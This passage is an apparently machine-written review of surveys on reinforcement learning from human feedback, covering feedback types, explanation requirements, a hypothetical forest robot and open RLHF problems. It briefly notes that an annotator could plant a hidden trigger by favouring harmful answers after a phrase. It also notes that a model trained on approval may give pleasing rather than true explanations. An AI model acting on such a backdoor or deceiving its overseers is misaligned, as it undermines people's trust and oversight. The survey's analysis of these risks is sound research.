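Interventions help an agent reach a goal but don't define it. Every robot system described here also had a reward from another source, usually a classifier or a person who recognised success. When success is that easy to recognise and an operator can steer the robot through the task, corrections are better supported by evidence than any other signal, and on one task the robot failed completely without them. If the robot always starts from the same position with the object in its grip, a single demonstration and a set of rules may be enough. For movements too fast to correct, demonstrations recorded beforehand are more practical.

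Demonstrations and takeovers don't help when the goal itself is unclear. Nobody can take over a robot to show it what distance is uncomfortably close, and few people could demonstrate a backflip. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, classes and comparisons are still the right tools in these cases, with a preparation phase to avoid wasting the first questions.

Developers of language models should try a rubric if they can list the requirements, and collect comparisons if they cannot. Either way, it is worth paying for written reasons on a sample of answers, because they can reveal when a judge is right for the wrong reasons. AI judges make sense for rating large numbers of answers, provided that people regularly check the highest-rated ones, where training will concentrate the judge's mistakes.

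A more expressive signal is better only if people can supply the extra information reliably and the algorithm can use it. Wilde and colleagues' sliders showed that the potential to carry more information is not enough by itself.

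## What do the surveys require of these systems, and what do they leave unsolved?

The designers of a system that learns from people have to decide which feedback signal to use, who will teach the agent, which parts of its reasoning the teachers can see, and when it is ready for use. Several surveys set out requirements for these decisions or list the obstacles.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, catalogue what can go wrong with RLHF. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify the feedback people can give. Najar and Chetouani (2021) survey human advice, which they define as any teaching signal a teacher can communicate without performing the task. The table compares these three surveys with five others.

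| Survey | Scope | Question | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020 | Interactive reinforcement learning, seen from interface design | Which parts of an algorithm can people influence? | Covers few methods that learn the whole reward from people |
| Najar and Chetouani, 2021 | Human advice of every kind | How can an agent learn from advice? | Little depth on RLHF |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | RLHF, mainly for language models | What can go wrong, and could better RLHF fix it? | Theory and benchmarks |
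| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023 | RLHF with a learned reward model, mainly for control tasks | How does each step work? | Feedback that only helps an agent reach a goal it already has |
| Retzlaff and colleagues, 2024 | Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, mainly for robots | What must an agent explain, and to whom? | RLHF methods in detail, bias and fairness |
| Metz and colleagues, 2024 | Feedback types in 141 papers | What kinds of feedback exist, and what makes feedback good? | What the agent communicates back |
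| Coroiu and colleagues, 2026 | 20 studies of robots trained by people | What have experiments measured? | Studies that measured effects on only one side |
| Dallas and colleagues, 2026 | 20 studies of people teaching robots | How does a robot's behaviour change the teaching? | Language models |

Kaufmann and colleagues identify the first two blind spots by judging earlier surveys against the scope of their own. Their criteria are a learned reward model, human feedback as the only source of the goal, feedback during training, and an agent that never has to wait for a person. A survey that lacks one of these may have had another purpose.

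### Four phases and four measures

Retzlaff and colleagues combine a survey with a position paper. They argue that all reinforcement learning is human-in-the-loop and that explanation is critical to its success in the real world. They set separate requirements for the development, learning, evaluation and deployment phases. A team normally goes through these phases in order, but may return to an earlier one after evaluation.

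Three kinds of people take part. A machine learning specialist builds the agent. A domain expert, such as a forester, knows the task but not the technical details of the model. An end-user works with the finished product and may not be able to tell whether its policy is correct.

Retzlaff and colleagues judge explanations by four measures, which they adopt from an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning:

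- *Fidelity* is how truthfully an explanation describes the model. If a heat map marks a fallen log as the main reason for a robot's detour, a tester can erase the log from the camera image and check that the planned route changes more than it does when other objects disappear. If the explanation is a simpler copy of the model, the tester can compare their outputs. Suppose the model gives a detour a probability of 0.9 in one scene and 0.2 in another, and the copy gives 0.8 and 0.4. The mean squared error is then (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025.
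- *Relevance* is how much the explanation helps with the task at hand. Retzlaff and colleagues see no good automatic measure and recommend asking users.
- *Speed* is the time it takes to produce the explanation.
- *Mental load* is the effort of understanding it. Possible substitutes for measuring effort directly are the number of features in the explanation, the length of a path through a decision tree, and the overlap between parts of the explanation.

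| Phase | Who takes part | What explanations must provide | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Specialists, who define the states, actions and reward | A comparison with other versions of the model, with quick views for routine checks and exhaustive ones for close inspection | Fidelity |
| Learning | Domain experts, who score, advise, compare and demonstrate, with specialists supervising | Language the expert understands, delivered fast enough for a fluent exchange | Fidelity, relevance, speed |
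| Evaluation | Domain experts and specialists, who test the policy and decide whether to release it | A summary of the learned behaviour that works for large models and shows what training changed | Fidelity, relevance, mental load |
| Deployment | End-users, who decide where and how to use the agent | Short, clear messages that do not get in the way of the work | All four |

Deployment is the most demanding phase, because if a message arrives several seconds late, the user may already have missed the moment to step in. Retzlaff and colleagues also want explanations to be two-way from the learning phase onwards, so that people can question or correct them. They concede that this kind of exchange is still at an early stage.

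None of the measures in the table tests whether an explanation led to a better agent. Retzlaff and colleagues first define performance as the success of the system being explained, but then measure it as the milliseconds needed to produce an explanation. An explanation could therefore be true, relevant, quick and easy to read without improving any score the teacher gives.

Measures used as substitutes for mental load, such as compactness, can also be misleading. A one-line formula is more compact than a paragraph, but most foresters would find the paragraph easier to understand.

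### A robot in the forest

Retzlaff and colleagues illustrate the requirements with an imagined robot in a forest. It must find its way over rough ground to a given spot, do a job there, such as identifying tree species, and interact with its operator and anyone else it meets.

During development, the greatest danger is an unnoticed basic mistake, such as a wrongly specified reward that stops the robot from learning to navigate. Specialists build physical knowledge into the model and express its policy as blocks of code, which suits programmers. They can also query the robot about why it stopped and what it treated as an obstacle, and compare its graph of points of interest with the real terrain.

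In the learning phase, a forester accompanies the robot. The robot shows what it sees and highlights the parts of the image that influenced it, and the forester marks which paths are passable. The robot slows down when it is unsure, so the forester can see where feedback would be most useful. It can also learn about the terrain by following the forester along a safe route.

In the evaluation phase, the team tests the robot in other forests, terrain and weather. They deliberately make user errors, such as sending the robot to a place it can't reach. They also test whether a robot that has practised ten tasks in a row starts to fail on the eleventh. The forester and the specialists use a graph of the policy to see what has changed since the last version, and estimates of the robot's uncertainty to find its blind spots. They then decide whether to release the robot or train it further.

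In daily use the messages become much simpler. A warning light or a sound signals uncertainty, and a start-up check, like the one on a car's dashboard, shows that everything is working. The operator can open a display of what the robot perceives, correct its mistakes, and switch explanations off. The robot should ask for help only when it needs to, because a robot that asks constantly doesn't save the operator any work.

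The example illustrates the phases and how the requirements could fit together, but nobody built this robot for the survey. The example therefore does not show whether a forester who received all these explanations would train a better robot.

### Is reinforcement learning always a human-in-the-loop method?

Retzlaff and colleagues call it short-sighted to treat reinforcement learning as an autonomous process, since people at least set the task and judge the result. This broad definition of human-in-the-loop includes even an agent that learns a board game by playing against itself for a programmed reward. Findings about the consistency of human teachers don't apply to such an agent, because no teacher scored its moves.

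Coroiu and colleagues draw the boundary more tightly and exclude studies in which people only designed the reward.

The broad definition also weakens the case for involving people more. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop methods can overcome many difficulties of reinforcement learning, including slow exploration and the gap between simulation and reality. This can be true only under the narrow definition, which allows for projects that don't use such methods. If every project already uses them, as the broad definition implies, they cannot explain why some projects succeed.

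### Is explanation critical?

The argument for explanation is that trained agents often solve problems in ways that people would not, and that their solutions can fail in new conditions. People therefore need to understand an agent to correct it, judge its safety and trust it to the right degree. Explanations supply that understanding, so the success of reinforcement learning in the real world depends on them.

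The claim is too strong if "critical" means necessary. ChatGPT is Retzlaff and colleagues' leading example of success with human feedback, but in the standard procedure behind it, annotators compare finished answers without being told why the model wrote them. The operators who trained robot arms with HIL-SERL only watched and corrected them, and the arms succeeded in every test attempt. The claim is easier to defend where failures injure people and someone has to approve the agent before it is used. A surgeon or a forester may reasonably refuse to rely on a machine if a good test record is the only evidence for it.

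Explanations also may not lead to understanding. Retzlaff and colleagues note that heat maps can create false trust and that summaries can oversimplify a policy. They also cite a finding that explanations of a network are unreliable until it is fully trained. This is a problem during learning, when the teacher is working with a partly trained agent.

Some of their best evidence for that phase concerns explanations from the person to the agent, rather than the reverse. In one method, a teacher who scores an action negatively also describes a situation in which it would have been right. For the button-pressing arm, this might be "going down would have been correct above the button". Agents learned considerably faster with these explanations. In another method, people marked the relevant parts of an image, which improved learning and reduced the feedback the agent needed. Both results support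 richer feedback, but they don't show that teachers do better when the agent explains itself.

The evidence for showing teachers the right behaviour is stronger. Solomon and colleagues' participants recognised harmful updates far more often when they compared the two policies on a revealing board. This fits the requirement that evaluators be able to compare versions, although the participants saw only demonstrations, not explanations of how either policy worked.

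Retzlaff and colleagues suggest using language models to produce explanations in ordinary language. But if a model explains itself and is also trained on people's approval, it may learn to give explanations that people like, whether or not they are true. Of the four measures, only fidelity would detect this, and fidelity is hard to test when the explanation is a fluent paragraph about a very large network.

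### How many requirements rest on user studies?

Few of the requirements are supported by evidence from users. Retzlaff and colleagues ran no study of their own, and they introduce many recommendations with "we propose" or "we suggest". The warning light and the start-up check are analogies with cars. The demands for simple messages, shortcuts and a feeling of control come from general rules of interface design, which have a long history but were not written for agents that learn.

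The surveys cite some research on people. One study found that trainers preferred questions that revealed what the robot had learned so far. Another reported that explaining why an agent did not take a different action satisfied users and increased their trust. Bar charts helped people with a scientific background but added to the mental load of others. On-screen guides that helped at first could later hold back performance and learning. These studies support particular techniques, but none tests the requirements of a whole phase.

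Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that most work on explainable AI relies heavily on researchers' assumptions about what makes a good explanation, and they call for guidelines based on users' expectations. To test the central claim directly, researchers could have two groups of domain experts train the same agent for the same time, one with explanations and one with only a view of its behaviour, and then compare the finished agents.

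### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues survey the problems with RLHF, covering over 250 papers according to the survey's announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. They group the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. They call a problem *tractable* if better RLHF could address it, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Their headings list 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones.

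| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and annotators who sabotage the data | 4, including tasks too difficult for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the cost and difficulty of testing it | 4, including the use of one reward for a diverse society |
| Policy | 4, including a loss of variety in the answers | 2, including wrong goals learned from correct rewards |
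| Joint training | 2, including errors that distort later data | 0 |

Annotators often talk freely with the model, so a malicious one could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. This problem is tractable because better selection and checking of annotators would help. Selection can also go wrong without malice. OpenAI chose its annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

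On difficult tasks, people can give wrong feedback even when they take more care. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards if two goals always coincide during training. If the green button were always the leftmost object on the table, a robot arm rewarded for pressing it might learn to press whatever is on the left. The mistake would show only when somebody moved the button.

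Training the reward model and the policy together can make the reward model's errors hard to correct. If the reward model underrates a good style of answer, the policy stops producing it, and people never get to correct the error. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because developers can train the two in step or use other strategies to limit the drift.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their labels, "tractable" and "fundamental", are not firm, and they describe several as marginal. For example, they call vulnerability to deliberate attack tractable, while noting that reliable protection against realistic attacks has not yet been achieved. A more basic difficulty is that they call the problem of setting a reward for a diverse society fundamental because it belongs to alignment in general. If so, abandoning RLHF would not solve it either, and it does not fit their definition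 of a fundamental problem. They call a limited view of the agent's behaviour tractable because developers can show annotators everything the policy observes. But a complete log of a long task may take days to read, and they recognise that a lack of time can leave people with only a partial view.

It is safer to read "fundamental" as advice about where to spend effort. Developers can reduce these problems but should not plan on eliminating them, so they also need safeguards that do not fail in the same cases as RLHF.

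Casper and colleagues also ask companies to tell the public or auditors how they trained their models, which requires no technical advance. The list includes how they selected and trained annotators, how they chose the examples, what type of feedback they collected, and whether the reward model treated disagreement as noise. It also includes tests of the reward model and the policy, the failures the company expects, and its plans for monitoring.

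### Nine ways to describe feedback

Metz and colleagues look more closely at the feedback a person gives. They began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on reinforcement learning, and revised their categories with outside experts. Their final set contains 141 papers from 2008 to 2024. They describe feedback along nine dimensions, of which the first three concern the person, the next three the interface, and the last three the model. The table applies these dimensions to two signals for the button-pressing arm.

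| Dimension | Options | A thumb for one move | A demonstration of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Volunteered, on request | Either | Usually volunteered |
| Relation | Absolute, relative | Absolute | Absolute |
| Content | One instance, a feature, the context | One instance | One instance |
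| Target | Observed, hypothetical | Observed | Hypothetical |
| Time span | Step, segment, episode, whole behaviour | Step | Usually an episode |
| Choices | Two, several, unlimited | Two | Practically unlimited |
| Exclusivity | Only source of reward, one of several | Either | Either |

A comparison of two clips differs from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down mainly because it is relative and covers a longer time span. Feedback about a feature might be "always keep the gripper level", which applies to many moves. Feedback about the context might be "I can't see small objects well", which describes the teacher rather than the arm and helps the designer judge how far to trust that teacher's feedback.

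In principle, the options combine in 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 4,608 ways. Many combinations make little sense, and Metz and colleagues place only 14 established types of feedback in the scheme. Even so, the usual choice between two answers is narrow compared with the range of possible feedback.

Some feedback can fit more than one category. Metz and colleagues list corrections as feedback on observed behaviour, but elsewhere they say that a correction requires the person to imagine a hypothetical alternative. An operator who takes over a robot arm is both responding to what the arm did and imagining what it could do instead.

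They also describe what a program has to do with the message. It starts with a raw measurement m, such as a key press or a spoken remark, and a translation step φ produces the target T that the person meant and a value r:

φ(m) = (T, r)

A thumbs-up has a value of +1 and a thumbs-down has a value of −1. If someone tells a household robot "you got the carpet wet", the program must work out that the target was carrying a dripping mop across the carpet and that the value is negative. Sophie's algorithm failed at this step when teachers praised an unused bowl to mean "use this next".

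The engagement dimension also affects the mathematics. The program's method of selecting targets is known when it asks for feedback, but people who volunteer feedback choose the targets themselves, and their choices carry information. Metz and colleagues suggest that silence may then mean agreement, whereas TAMER learns nothing from it. In Coroiu and colleagues' experiment, volunteered thumbs reflected people's sense of safety better than prompted ones, which is a reason to take the information in people's choices seriously.

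### What makes feedback good?

Metz and colleagues condense the quality criteria in the literature to seven:

- *Expressiveness*: people can say what they mean.
- *Ease*: giving the feedback takes little time and effort.
- *Definiteness*: the system knows how uncertain the person and the measurement are.
- *Context independence*: the meaning does not depend heavily on the person, the interface or earlier feedback.
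- *Precision*: the same behaviour gets the same feedback again.
- *Unbiasedness*: errors do not all point in one direction.
- *Informativeness*: the feedback changes the reward model in a useful way.

The surveys derive requirements for three parts of a system. The interface should let people choose whether to evaluate, instruct or describe, without tiring them, and should record their uncertainty and circumstances. A processing stage should translate different kinds of feedback into a common form, correct for known errors and choose good questions to ask. The reward model should learn from all the kinds of feedback together and use feedback sparingly.

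No system can maximise all seven qualities. Offering fewer options should make answers more precise, but it also lowers the maximum information an answer can convey. A richer interface takes more effort to learn. Bias is particularly hard to measure because measuring it requires a set of behaviours whose true value is known, and a designer who knew the true values for the whole task would hardly need the feedback.

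Several of the links between dimensions and qualities are hypotheses. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent kind of feedback, but this still needs a direct test. They also expect people to find instructions and descriptions more expressive than scores. Participants in Wilde and colleagues' study did not find a slider more expressive than a simple choice, so extra options alone are not enough to make feedback feel more expressive.

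Metz and colleagues checked the framework by building it into software and interviewing experts. This is reasonable evidence that the categories can organise a real system, but it does not show whether a system that meets the requirements trains better agents. Their later comparison of six feedback types, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, began to address that question but used simulated feedback, which leaves out both expressiveness and ease.

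### What studies with real people and robots have measured

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed studies that measured effects on both the robot and the people training it. Two reviewers independently screened 199 records from the Scopus database, and only 20 studies met that requirement.

Ten of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Coroiu and colleagues name five larger studies, but say that even these did not recruit the people who would eventually use the robots. Their citations give the following counts:

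| What the researchers measured | Studies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback given | 8 |
| User satisfaction | 5 |
| Mental workload | 5 |
| Safety of the robot's actions, such as collisions | 4 |
| Correctness of the feedback | 2 |
| Timing of the feedback | 1 |
| How explainable or predictable the robot was | 1 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Perceived safety | 1 |

The last three rows matter most for Retzlaff and colleagues' argument. They say that trust is essential to deployment and that explanation is critical throughout, yet these studies measured each only once. The review therefore shows that researchers who train robots with human feedback have hardly begun to test these claims, and it neither confirms nor refutes them.

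Coroiu and colleagues searched one database, and their search terms did not include "explanation" or "trust", so they may have missed studies on both. But they included only studies that measured something about the people involved, so the share that measured trust could well be even lower among all studies of robots trained by people.

The surveys recommend that researchers run experiments in realistic settings with the intended users, measure trust, stress and perceived safety, and check whether giving feedback distracts people from their main job. Such distraction is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where giving feedback is often the participant's only task, whereas a warehouse worker may have to rate a robot while lifting crates.

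### Where the surveys agree and disagree

The five surveys by Casper, Kaufmann, Retzlaff, Metz, Coroiu and their colleagues all treat human feedback as noisy and expensive. They also describe people as changing with their circumstances or differing from one another in ways that matter for training. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because the authors read one another's work. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues recommend Casper and colleagues' survey for further reading, and Metz and colleagues build on earlier surveys. But the experiments on repeated ratings, drifting standards and disagreement among teachers support the same conclusions.

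The surveys disagree about how closely people should be involved. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it key to a practical system that the agent never waits for a person and that nobody has to be present all the time. Retzlaff and colleagues want a fluent exchange between teacher and agent. The evidence favors different approaches for different tasks. Language models could hardly learn from millions of answers if a person had to watch each one, while the robot arms that learned most reliably had an operator ready to take over.

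The surveys also differ on pre-training, in which an agent learns from other data before people teach it. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend it because people can judge sensible behaviour more easily than random movement, and Coroiu and colleagues found it in several of their studies. Casper and colleagues list it as a source of problems because a language model starts from internet text, and prejudices in that text can persist through later training. These points can both be true, since a robot that has practised moving in simulation has had little exposure to human prejudices.

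Some requirements are prominent in only one survey:

- Retzlaff and colleagues specify different explanations for specialists, domain experts and end-users in each phase.
- Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose how they collected feedback and handled disagreement, and raise the pay and working conditions of annotators. They cite a report that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour for distressing work.
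- Metz and colleagues want the interface to record a teacher's uncertainty and circumstances along with each answer.
- Coroiu and colleagues require studies to measure the person as well as the robot.

The demands for disclosure and for records of context would strengthen each other. A company can report how it treated disagreement only if it recorded who gave which answer and under what instructions. These records also contain personal information, so an auditor may need to see more than the public does.

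### Which problems has later work reduced?

Some of the problems seem smaller now than when the surveys were published. For each of these, the table lists one advance and the main difficulty that remains.

| Problem | What has reduced it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People place "good" at different points on a scale | Yu and colleagues' filter learns each teacher's dividing line | It needs many ratings from each person |
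| Reward models for language models make little use of written feedback | Developers can train AI judges on people's reasons as well as their choices | The judge inherits the person's blind spots |
| Reward models treat disagreement as noise | Newer models predict a range of scores or take account of a user's group | Somebody must still decide whose interests count |
| Overoptimisation | Fresh labels between rounds of training push back the point of decline | The gains level off, and people may miss the same flaws again |
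| Teachers see only part of what happened | A designer can model what the teacher saw and believed | Several rewards may still fit the feedback |
| Training takes too much human time | Preparation saves early questions, and operators' corrections train some robot skills in about an hour | An operator has to be able to do the task and stay alert |
| Teachers cannot tell whether an update helped | Seeing two policies where they differ most improves people's choices | Finding the most revealing situation took the true score |

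Most of these advances concern the algorithm or the data. Progress has been slower on problems that stem from the limits of human understanding. AI judges can point out errors that a tired annotator would miss, but someone still has to establish when the judge is right, and on the hardest tasks nobody may be able to. Casper and colleagues raised this objection to AI feedback in 2023. Better judges have since pushed the limit to harder tasks but have not removed it.
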